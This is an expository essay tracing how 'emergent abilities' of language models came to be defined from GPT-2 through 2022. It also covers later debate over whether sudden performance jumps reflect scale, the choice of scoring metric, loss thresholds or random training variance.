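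Branwen used arithmetic to explain why. A network can probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so at first memorising is the easier way to lower the loss. But the web contains far too many sums to memorise. He argued that with enough data and a large enough network, the general method becomes easier than memorising, and the network may switch to it fairly suddenly. He thought the ability to learn from examples had arisen in much the same way, and that GPT-2 had been too small or had trained too little to acquire it. This was a plausible guess, but he had not looked inside a network to check.

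Branwen also put GPT-3's loss at 1.73 and calculated that a successor with a thousand times the computing power would reach 1.24. He believed GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss of 3.3. That comparison appears to mix units, because 3.3 uses base-2 logarithms and 1.73 uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the drop was closer to a quarter. If so, GPT-3's new abilities came from a smaller fall in loss than he thought.

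When he asked himself what the successor would be able to do, he answered "I don't know", and he didn't know of anyone who did. He was confident that new abilities would depend on scale, but he didn't think anyone could foresee which ones would appear.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), who had spent a lot of time with GPT-2, was much less impressed. A May 2020 post, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*, calls the new model "just a bigger GPT-2". The complaint was partly about the testing, which nostalgebraist later compared to meeting a superintelligent alien and reporting only its score on an IQ test that it took while drunk and playing eight games of chess.

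nostalgebraist gave a fuller argument in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), an unfinished draft. It accepts that the loss will keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would need most human abilities. What nostalgebraist doubted was that any affordable increase in size would bring models much closer to that ideal. The draft predicts that larger models will be "highly impactful, but banal". They will automate routine work with language, but they won't be smart in any way that GPT-2 was not. They will still be relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and "little will come of it".

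Much of the draft is about prompts. A few-shot score measures both whether a model can do a task and whether it can tell which task the tester wants. Larger models are better at both, so a rising score may exaggerate how much their underlying ability has improved. On most tests, GPT-3 with examples did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. Nostalgebraist reasoned that either GPT-3 could do far more than the tests showed, or the extra size had achieved very little.

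Another blogger, janus, had looked more closely at GPT-3's translations from French. When the prompt had no examples, GPT-3 often wrote another French phrase or a blank line instead of a translation. When it did translate, it seemed to do about as well as it did with examples. This suggests that GPT-3 could already translate and that the examples mostly helped it recognize the task. This explanation fits French well but fits three-digit addition less well, because the smaller models failed at addition even with 50 examples.

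nostalgebraist also had a mathematical reason to expect gradual change. Because the penalty for each token is logarithmic, raising the probability of the right word from 1% to 2% lowers the penalty by exactly as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore favours small improvements in whatever a model does worst, and a model should go from understanding something 10% of the time to 11%, without any leap. But rare subjects contribute little to the average loss, so a small model may still neglect them.

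OpenAI researchers had suggested that small models name George Washington whatever the question, and that a model needs about 3 billion parameters to understand the order of US presidents. To test this, nostalgebraist gave models a list of presidents and checked how they ranked the possible next names. Even small versions of GPT-2 often had the right president among their ten most probable answers, so knowledge that seemed to appear at a certain size had already been developing in smaller models.

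The draft admits one exception to gradual improvement, GPT-3's arithmetic, which had changed suddenly "for some reason".

### How the predictions fared

Branwen was right that models would keep gaining abilities as developers made them larger, but wrong to doubt that GPT-3 would lead many organisations to change course, let alone start an arms race. He had also asked, without quite predicting it, whether laboratories would soon be discussing models a hundred times larger that worked with images and video and formed the core of agents trained on thousands of tasks, such as coding. The answer was "Roughly, yes", according to a note added to *The Scaling Hypothesis* in October 2025.

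nostalgebraist was right that larger models would have a great impact, but wrong about abstract reasoning, since systems built on language models now solve open problems in research mathematics. The criticism of prompts has held up better. In a note from November 2021, nostalgebraist pointed to a method that uses training to find a good prompt, instead of relying on a person to write one. With it, GPT models did about as well as BERT models of similar size on a standard set of language tests, so ordinary prompts really had hidden some of what they could do.

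Neither side's view has been tested cleanly, because developers did more than make GPT-3 larger. In 2020, Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling up text prediction alone would probably reach a limit. They suggested adding images, having models learn goals from people, and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Developers have since done all three, so we can't tell from current models what size alone would have achieved.

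The claim that sudden changes are rare was the first to face contrary evidence. Four months after writing the draft, nostalgebraist published it with another note acknowledging early results from BIG-bench, a large collection of difficult tests for language models. The organisers had presented four tasks as examples. Performance improved smoothly with model size on two of them and jumped at around 100 billion parameters on the other two.

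## How did "emergent ability" get its definition in 2022?

When the organisers of BIG-bench showed their first two jumps in performance in 2021, the most prominent use of "emergent" in AI was for behaviour that nobody had built in. Between August 2021 and June 2022, four papers and a blog post changed the meaning to an ability that appears once a model is big enough. The new definition leaves out most of what had surprised people about GPT-2.

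### Behaviour that nobody built in

In August 2021, more than a hundred researchers at Stanford introduced the term "foundation model" for models, such as BERT and GPT-3, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Their report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), called behaviour emergent if it is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

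By this definition, AI had been growing more emergent for thirty years. In the 1990s, programmers increasingly let an algorithm learn how to do a task from examples instead of writing out the method themselves. They still had to decide which features of a sentence or picture the algorithm should use. From about 2010, deep neural networks learned the features too. With GPT-3, even the ability to learn a task from a prompt emerged.

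The definition doesn't mention size, so a small spam filter that learns which words are suspicious would qualify. Size comes in only with the main example, GPT-3. Bommasani and colleagues attributed its in-context learning to scale and said nobody had anticipated it. The claim that nobody had anticipated it is doubtful, because OpenAI's researchers had already put solved examples in GPT-2's prompts for translation and trivia, so they at least suspected that examples would help.

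Bommasani and colleagues worried about emergence partly because so many systems were by then adapted from the same few models. A flaw that nobody intended or noticed in a model passes to every product based on it. The worry applies whether the flaw appears suddenly at 100 billion parameters or is present at every size.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, credits the new term with also leading researchers to ask about a language model's capabilities, when they had mostly judged models by how well they predicted text like their training text. This shift made the later definition possible, because people can describe a capability as absent in one model and present in the next, whereas a loss only goes up or down.

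### Size enters the definition

In January 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, made scale part of the definition of "emergence" in a series of posts called "More Is Different for AI", named after Anderson's essay. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) used the word for qualitative changes that come from quantitative increases in scale. It reserved "phase transition" for cases where the change is sharp.

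Several of his examples are about AI research as a whole. Warren Weaver proposed statistical translation in 1949, but IBM published its first such model only in 1988. The model learned from 2.87 million sentences, which would have been hard to use before the 1980s because storage was so expensive. A gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 by 1990. He also cites GPT-2 and GPT-3 translating from a few examples in the prompt. GPT-3's score rose from 5 to 25 BLEU as the model grew from roughly 100 million to 400 million parameters.

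A third example, grokking, happens without any change in the model's size. In 2021 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on artificial logic and maths problems. After 1,000 steps, the networks got every training problem right and almost every new one wrong. After about 100,000 steps, their accuracy on new problems suddenly began to rise, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

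Steinhardt concluded that predicting AI by extending past trends is self-defeating, because one of those trends is that trends break more and more often. He dated his four breaks to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021. Four dates that one person picked are weak evidence, and he admitted in a footnote that the list probably favoured recent events. He also called all four breaks phase transitions, although storage prices fell gradually, so by the end of the post he was no longer keeping strictly to the distinction he had drawn at the start.

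A week later, in *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022), he summed up emergent behaviour as new capabilities "not explicitly designed or intended, simply as a result of scaling", a phrase that combines the Stanford meaning with the new one.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic connected the jumps to the scaling laws in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that developers can predict a large model's loss quite precisely before training it, but not which specific abilities it will have. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a single day.

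A model's overall loss can fall smoothly while its ability at one task jumps, because any one task makes up only a tiny share of the text. The model can master the task without a visible change in its overall loss, as in Gwern Branwen's example of pronouns. But this does not explain why the gain would be sudden. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was unclear when or why such jumps happen.

They gave three examples. The first was GPT-3's addition. The second was Gopher, a DeepMind model, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects including mathematics, history and law. Small versions of Gopher scored under 30%, when guessing would give 25%, and the version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%. The third was a set of Google models that write computer programs. The share of their programs that solved a given problem hardly rose as the models grew a hundredfold to 68 billion parameters,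 then rose from 6% to 13% when the size roughly doubled to 138 billion.

The Gopher result is weaker evidence of a jump, although it looks the most dramatic. The next-largest version had 7.1 billion parameters, and with no model in the fortyfold gap between them, the score could have climbed steadily. The Google models were close together in size, but their scores rose by only seven points.

Ganguli and colleagues also described the surprise of finding an ability that nobody had thought to test for. The makers of AI Dungeon had moved from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and fine-tuned it for fantasy role-playing, and players discovered that with the right inputs the model would discuss any topic. This kind of surprise doesn't depend on the shape of a scaling curve, and it can happen even if smaller models have the ability too.

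### A number for breakthroughs

The full BIG-bench results came out in June 2022. The collection had grown to 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions, who tried to choose problems too hard for the models of the time. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the 450, scores rose with model size but were still poor compared with people's. Scores improved gradually on tasks that depend on knowledge or memory, but tended to improve suddenly at a certain size on tasks with several steps or a brittle scoring method.

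BIG-bench's organisers also proposed a way to measure suddenness. Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be the scores of models in order of size, and let $I$ be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest came from a smaller model than the lowest. Then

$$\text{breakthroughness} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad \text{linearity} = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

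A single very large step raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median. If eight models improve in seven equal steps, breakthroughness and linearity both equal 7. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition stay nearly flat for six models and then rise steeply, which gives a breakthroughness of about 321 and a linearity of about 2.9.

This measure is good for finding jumps but unreliable for comparing their sizes. The median step in the series that produced the 321 is a quarter of a percentage point, or five problems out of 2,000, so slight chance differences in the small models' scores could have halved or doubled that figure.

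Luck can also affect whether scores jump at all. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) applied the same two formulas to small networks that they trained hundreds of times, changing only the random starting point. With some starting points the scores rose smoothly with size, and with others they jumped. Most of the curves researchers debated in 2022 had one model at each size.

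### The definition

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, published their survey the same month. They took their general idea of emergence from Steinhardt and narrowed it. They wrote that an ability of a language model is emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in ...". Two of the co-authors, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, had also co-written the Stanford report, but the new definition, unlike the report's, applies whether or not anyone constructed the ability. Berti and colleagues call it the first definition made specifically for language models, and the most widely used. McKenzie reports that the paper received more than 5,500 citations in four years.

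The definition itself includes only one of the four claims that "emergent" can combine, which is that the ability depends on scale. An ability whose score rose steadily from zero would meet it. But Wei and colleagues added that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extending the trend from small models, and that the score stays near random up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above random. They called this a phase transition. Steinhardt had defined that term to mean only the sharp cases of emergence, though he used it more loosely. Wei and colleagues described every emergent ability as sharp.

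They trained no new models. They collected published scores and plotted each model as a point, with performance on the vertical axis and the computing operations (FLOPs) used in training on the horizontal. A common estimate for the number of operations is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes to about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. All eight versions of GPT-3 trained on the same number of tokens, so $C$ grows in proportion to $N$ and the curve has the same shape whichever is on the axis. This is also why Wei and colleagues did not plot scores against the amount of data, which many developers had kept fixed.

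The choice between measuring scale in parameters or computation matters more when comparing models from different families. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but trained on about four times as many tokens, so the two used nearly the same computation. On MMLU, both were near chance at 7 billion parameters and far above it in their largest versions. Chinchilla's threshold is a quarter of Gopher's in parameters but about the same in computation.

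Wei and colleagues also plotted performance against a third measure of scale, the model's perplexity on WikiText-103, and warned that no single number captures scale. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) supports using perplexity. On six BIG-bench tasks with high "breakthroughness", a measure of how suddenly performance improves with scale, scores rose steeply once a model's perplexity on held-out text fell below 8. Across BIG-bench, models of different sizes with the same perplexity had similar accuracy.

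The table gives some of the thresholds in the survey.

| Ability | Model family | Smallest model that showed it | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40 million | $8.9 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Maths word problems, benefit from chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA | 68 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
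| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | Gopher | 280 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

Chain-of-thought prompting means giving the model solved problems with the working written out, so that it writes its own working before it answers. With LaMDA, a Google model built for conversation, it beat ordinary prompting on maths word problems only in versions with about 68 billion parameters or more. Wei and colleagues counted a technique as emergent if it did nothing, or did harm, until the model was large enough. This stretches the definition because it compares results with those from another way of prompting instead of with guessing, so a small model might solve some of the problems with either kind of prompt and still count as lacking the ability.

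Wei and colleagues were most struck by the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average. The researchers thought this might mean that answering questions across so many subjects requires a model above a certain size. Scores rose most in the humanities and social sciences and least in science and mathematics. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the jumps on MMLU to models learning to answer in the form the exam requires. If so, the smaller models probably already had some of the knowledge.

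Two of the paper's authors went through 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, agreed on a label for each, and classed 67 as emergent. Of these, 25 first emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM, then Google's newest and largest model family. Scores on 58 other tasks rose smoothly with model size, and on 45 no model beat guessing. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, for instance because the task had too few questions or the scores were unrelated to size.

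Wei and colleagues admitted that "near-random" is a matter of judgement, and their lists reflect this. Berti and colleagues count a task about the periodic table among BIG-bench's high-breakthroughness tasks, but Wei and colleagues put it among those that improve smoothly. Wei and colleagues also list TruthfulQA as emergent because of Gopher, yet BIG-bench's version of the same test is among the tasks whose scores were unrelated to model size. "Emergent" therefore seems to describe a test together with a particular set of models, so the list is not a catalogue of abilities that are emergent in themselves.

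Wei and colleagues also found no type of task that reliably emerges. A high proportion of tasks involving analogies, word meanings and social reasoning were emergent. The proportion was fairly low for arithmetic, even though it had supplied the first famous example. Performance on simple arithmetic improved smoothly with scale, a modified version was emergent, and no model could yet do arithmetic with several steps. The researchers also examined whether the scoring method could be creating the jumps, an objection that others soon developed much further.

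### The Word in Context test

Wei and colleagues' best argument for taking emergence seriously is that GPT-3's developers misdiagnosed one of its failures. On the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing at any size. Its developers suspected that the problem was the kind of model they had built, which reads text in one direction and learns by predicting the next token. A model that reads in both directions, or learns by filling in gaps, can compare two sentences more directly, so they suggested training one about as large as GPT-3.

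This guess was reasonable because BERT-Large, which has both features and is far smaller than GPT-3, had scored roughly 70% after fine-tuning. The next result also seemed to fit. Chinchilla, another one-directional model, scored no better than chance even though it was trained with somewhat more computation than GPT-3.

Google then trained PaLM, which also reads in one direction and predicts the next token. The version with 62 billion parameters took about as much computation to train as GPT-3. The version with 540 billion took roughly eight times as much, and it scored clearly above chance. Both were trained on 780 billion tokens, so they differed mainly in size. Scaling could therefore help with this test, even though the curve had been flat in 2020.

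GPT-3's developers may still have been right about the alternative. BERT's score suggests that their remedy might have worked at a much smaller size, but none of the researchers discussed here trained the model they proposed. Wei and colleagues mention a later experiment in which a model could do several emergent BIG-bench tasks after a short extra round of training on filling in gaps in text. The threshold of 540 billion parameters is also imprecise. PaLM came in only three sizes, so the ability could have appeared anywhere between 62 billion and 540 billion.

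### Thresholds that move

Wei and colleagues said that the threshold sizes in the table are not fixed, and that better data or training could lower them. They listed 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM model did better than chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion were still near chance. That PaLM model had used slightly less computation than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. The tasks included logic puzzles, reading comprehension from a graduate entrance exam and guessing a film from emoji.

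"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" suggested that PaLM might have done better than LaMDA on 14 tasks because its training data included more computer code and more languages, or because it split numbers into digits. Testing these explanations would have meant retraining the model with each difference removed in turn, which was too expensive. One of the tasks, answering questions in Persian, apparently required both PaLM's data and a large enough model, since the 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM failed at it.

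Other thresholds also dropped within months. Jason Wei and others had found that fine-tuning on written instructions harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 68 billion. Victor Sanh and colleagues soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. People also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of much larger models without its extra training.

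A threshold is best read as a record of the smallest model in a given family that had passed a test by 2022. The survey also allows that some abilities may never emerge, because nothing like them is in the training data, and that others may emerge but stop improving well before they are useful.

### Would GPT-2 have qualified?

Most of GPT-2's results would not count as emergent under this definition, because the larger models were better at something the smallest could already do. On the Children's Book Test, where guessing would score 10%, the smallest of the four models already chose the right name 83.4% of the time. On LAMBADA, the smallest scored 46% and the largest 63%. BIG-bench's formula gives the LAMBADA scores a breakthroughness of 3.7, compared with 3 if they had risen in three equal steps.

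GPT-2's French translation is harder to classify. Steinhardt used GPT-2's translation scores as an example of emergence, and Radford and colleagues had written that models begin to beat trivial methods at translation only when they are large enough. But no BLEU score obviously corresponds to guessing, so it is unclear when a model stops being "near random". The result surprised GPT-2's developers, but the 2022 definition does not take that kind of surprise into account.

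Factual question answering comes closest to meeting the definition. On Natural Questions, the smallest model did no better than the 1.0% baseline and the largest got 4.1%, so in a narrow sense the ability was absent and then present. Whether 4.1% is "substantially" above the baseline is debatable. The four models also cover only a thirteenfold range of sizes, which is too narrow to show that the score was flat before it rose.

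Later evidence makes this case look even weaker. GPT-3 set a record on TriviaQA, another test of factual knowledge, and Wei and colleagues cite its scores as an example of smooth, predictable improvement. BIG-bench's knowledge tasks mostly improved gradually as well. GPT-2's 4.1% was therefore probably the low start of a long, steady improvement.

The meaning of "emergent" had shifted from "untrained" to "absent in smaller models". Wei and colleagues still noted that developers do not explicitly train models on the tasks in few-shot tests, but they no longer made this a requirement. Their table of emergent abilities includes eight-digit addition by a 40-million-parameter model that researchers had fine-tuned for that task. GPT-2's translation from French, which nobody had trained it to do and which its developers called surprising, would count as emergent only if smaller models lacked the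 ability.

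## Are the sudden jumps produced by the way ability is measured?

Many of the jumps in the 2022 survey depend on two ways of scoring a test. Exact match gives a model a point only if its whole answer is identical to the correct one, and multiple-choice grading gives it a point only if it assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, found that these two methods account for more than 92% of the BIG-bench abilities that Jason Wei had labelled emergent. They argued that the models may have been improving steadily, and that all-or-nothing scoring hid most of the improvement until late.

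### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose the answer to a sum is $L$ tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability $p$. If mistakes in different tokens are independent, the whole answer is right with probability $p^L$, and the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. For an answer of five tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected wrong tokens |
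|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a model's errors on each token are independent. Raising the model's accuracy per token from 0.2 to 0.5 removes 1.5 mistakes per answer on average, and so does raising it from 0.5 to 0.8. But exact match, the share of answers with no mistakes, rises by only about 3 percentage points in the first case and by about 30 in the second. With longer answers, exact match rises later and more steeply.

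Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to the scaling laws. If the loss per token is a power of the number of parameters $N$, with a constant $c$ and a negative exponent $\alpha$, then

$$p = e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{exact match} \approx p^L = e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

The loss falls smoothly, but exact match stays near zero for a long time and then climbs. The argument would work without this particular formula as long as the loss fell steadily, but it assumes that the mistakes are roughly independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that this isn't true, but found that the formula still gives curves much like the published ones.

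Small tests make the flat part of a performance curve look flatter. If answers are five tokens long, a model that gets each token right with probability 0.2 will answer about one question in 3,125 correctly, so on a test of 100 questions it will almost certainly score zero and seem to have no ability. If there are also few large models to test, the later rise in scores can look like a single step.

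Wei and colleagues had found part of this themselves in 2022. They took six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped, three with written answers and three with multiple choice. On all six, models of up to 27 billion parameters scored close to chance. But the loss on the correct answers fell as models grew within that range, so they were improving in a way that the scores didn't record. On the three tasks with written answers, however, the loss curve also bent visibly at about the model size where the scores jumped.

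Wei and colleagues still thought that scoring without partial credit was "at best an incomplete explanation" of the jumps, partly because three of the tasks with written answers also jumped under BLEU, ROUGE and other measures that give credit for partly correct answers. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Schaeffer and colleagues ran simulations in which BLEU and ROUGE also changed sharply when the error rate per token changed only a little. BLEU can give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because its score depends on matching runs of four words, which a three-word answer doesn't contain.

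The other reason, which turned out to be a harder problem, was that scores on many multiple-choice tests also jump. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single choice, so the $p^L$ formula doesn't apply to it.

### Rescoring GPT-3

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. They first asked the four sizes of GPT-3 then publicly available from OpenAI (350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters) to do arithmetic. Each model had to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, scores on longer answers showed the familiar jump as model size increased.

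The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. On this measure, the improvement with model size looked smooth. When they returned to exact match with many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with answer length roughly as $p^L$ predicts.

This is good evidence that the small models had some ability to do arithmetic. It is weaker evidence that nothing sudden happened as the models grew, because four points show little about the shape of a curve. None of the models had between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, the range in which most of GPT-3's original jump took place.

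Brown and colleagues' 2020 scores on three-digit addition allow a rough check. If each answer were four independent tokens, the fourth root of a model's score would be its chance of getting each token right. That chance is about 20% for the smallest model, 31% at 6.7 billion parameters, 54% at 13 billion and 95% at 175 billion. A roughly fiftyfold increase in size raised per-token accuracy by 11 points, and the next doubling raised it by 23. The jump is much gentler when measured per token, but the curve still bends clearly. GPT-3 often represents several digits as one token, so the answers were probably shorter than four tokens, which would leave even more of the jump.

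Edit distance also has a drawback for arithmetic. If the right answer is 5,934 and a model writes 1,934, the edit distance is small because only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 4,000.

For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-bench. They reasoned that if a model has really gained an ability suddenly, the jump should appear under any sensible metric. They found jumps under at most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics when they used the organisers' "breakthroughness" formula, and under four when they used Jason Wei's hand-made labels.

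Berti and colleagues object that the survey used a very strict cut-off, counting a curve as emergent only if it scored above 100 on this formula. The objection has some force, but the hand-made labels didn't depend on any cut-off and gave nearly the same result. It would be more worrying if BIG-bench used exact match and multiple-choice grading for nearly all its tasks, since finding 92% of the jumps with those two metrics would then be unsurprising. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, which makes this less of a problem.

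"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also warns that anyone who searches enough curves for jumps will probably find a few that are due to chance. BIG-bench has about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families of models, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper puts it at about a million).

In the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image networks, where nobody was known to have reported sudden new abilities. One set of networks compressed small photographs and then reconstructed them. Their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but when the researchers counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. Another set of networks learned to identify handwritten characters. Their accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but it jumped when the researchers gave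 credit only for getting several characters in a row right. These results show that a metric can create a jump where there was none, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues' paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They made its claims more careful between drafts. In the preprint of May 2023, they concluded that emergent abilities "are created by the researcher's choice of metrics", but in the published version they wrote that the choice of metrics "can" explain them. They also warned readers not to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and claimed only that some of those reported seem to be mirages.

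Schaeffer was less cautious in an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists thought the work had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. Berti and colleagues go further and deny that the rescored abilities "evaporated" at all.

### Why multiple-choice tests are harder to explain

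Schaeffer and colleagues explained the jumps on multiple-choice tests differently. On these tests, a small change in a model's probability for the right answer can move its score on a question from 0 to 1. This happens, for example, when a question has two options and the probability for the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.55.

But a jump on one question doesn't by itself produce a jump on a whole test. If the questions vary in difficulty, the jumps will come at different model sizes, and the average score will rise gradually. For the average to jump, scores on many questions have to jump at about the same model size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why they would.

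Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities themselves. For one question it is

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_j (y_j - q_j)^2$$

where $q_j$ is the model's probability for option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, the Brier score improved smoothly.

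But a Brier score can improve without the model getting any better at identifying the right answer. Consider a test with four options per question. A model that picks an option at random and gives it a probability of 1 will score 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75 on every question. Neither model can tell which option is right, but the second model's probabilities reflect that uncertainty. Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger versions of LaMDA gave less extreme probabilities on the three multiple-choice tasks they examined, so some of the smooth improvement may have come from this change.

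They had also compared the average probabilities of the right and wrong answers on those three tasks. The two averages moved together across the smaller models, then separated at the size where the scores began to rise. This suggests that something besides the scoring rule changed at that size, though one of the tasks had only 32 questions.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) returned to multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, testing five families of models on 12 benchmarks. The models had 70 million to 13 billion parameters, and most of the families included copies saved partway through training. For every question, the researchers checked how closely a model's result followed the computation used to train it.

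They measured the correlation with computation at each step of the calculation that produces a score. The calculation starts with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. It then compares this with the probabilities of the other listed options and picks the most probable one. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. After the comparison with the other options, that was true of only 40%. Picking the most probable option weakened the correlation further.

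Forecasting the probability of the right answer isn't enough to forecast a multiple-choice score, because the score also depends on how the model spreads the remaining probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If each wrong option has 0.2, the model is correct, but if one of them has 0.5, it is wrong. These differences don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the result only when one of them has nearly as much probability as the right answer.

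Switching to the Brier score didn't help much, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. On multiple-choice tests, a continuous metric may therefore produce a smoother curve that is still hard to predict. This qualifies the 2023 paper's claim that continuous metrics make progress both smooth and predictable.

### A threshold that survived a change of metric

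The most substantial evidence against the metric explanation comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same design and way of splitting text into tokens.

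Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss instead of size because a smaller model can outperform a larger one if it trains on more or better data. Meta's LLaMA-13B, for example, beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the MMLU exam, although it took less computation to train.

In their main experiment, they trained models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens and gave each copy 12 tests. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set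 of maths word problems.

Du and colleagues tested whether the scoring was responsible by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score. Both changed at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, had been improving before that point, but it had not fallen below 0.75, which a model can reach by giving all four options equal probability. So all-or-nothing scoring did not produce the threshold on these two exams.

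But performance starts to rise at a loss of 2.2 rather than jumping, and Du and colleagues write that it "gradually climbs" after that point. Their curves clearly have the flat stretch of an abrupt ability, but the steep rise is less clear.

They also did not repeat the check on the maths problems, where a model gets credit only for the exact final answer and the $p^L$ argument is most likely to apply. A continuous measure can still miss knowledge that a model can't yet express in the required form. If Zhao and colleagues are right that MMLU scores jump when models learn the exam's format, a model below the threshold might know some history and law and still give the correct option a probability of about 25%.

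The figure of 2.2 applies only to models with this training text and these tokens. Du and colleagues also cautioned that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales. Still, they proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This handles cases like LLaMA-13B better than the 2022 definition, but neither definition requires a jump.

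### Luck, and what small models can settle

Zhao and colleagues' study of random starting points suggests a third possibility, that the jump is real for a single model but not for models in general. In one task, they trained small networks to add and then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many network sizes, some networks did well, others did badly, and few fell in between.

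This explains why some starting points gave a jump and others a smooth rise. Suppose good networks score 90% and bad ones 10%, and the share of good networks is 25% at the smallest size, 50% at the next and 75% at the largest. The average score then rises steadily, from 30% to 50% to 70%. A developer who trains only one network at each size never sees this average. Their scores might be 10, 10 and 90%, which looks like a breakthrough, or 90, 90 and 90%, which looks as though size makes no difference.

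Developers can't repeat this check on the models that started the argument, because training a model like GPT-3 hundreds of times would cost far too much. So nobody knows whether a second 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, trained from a different starting point, would have been as good at addition.

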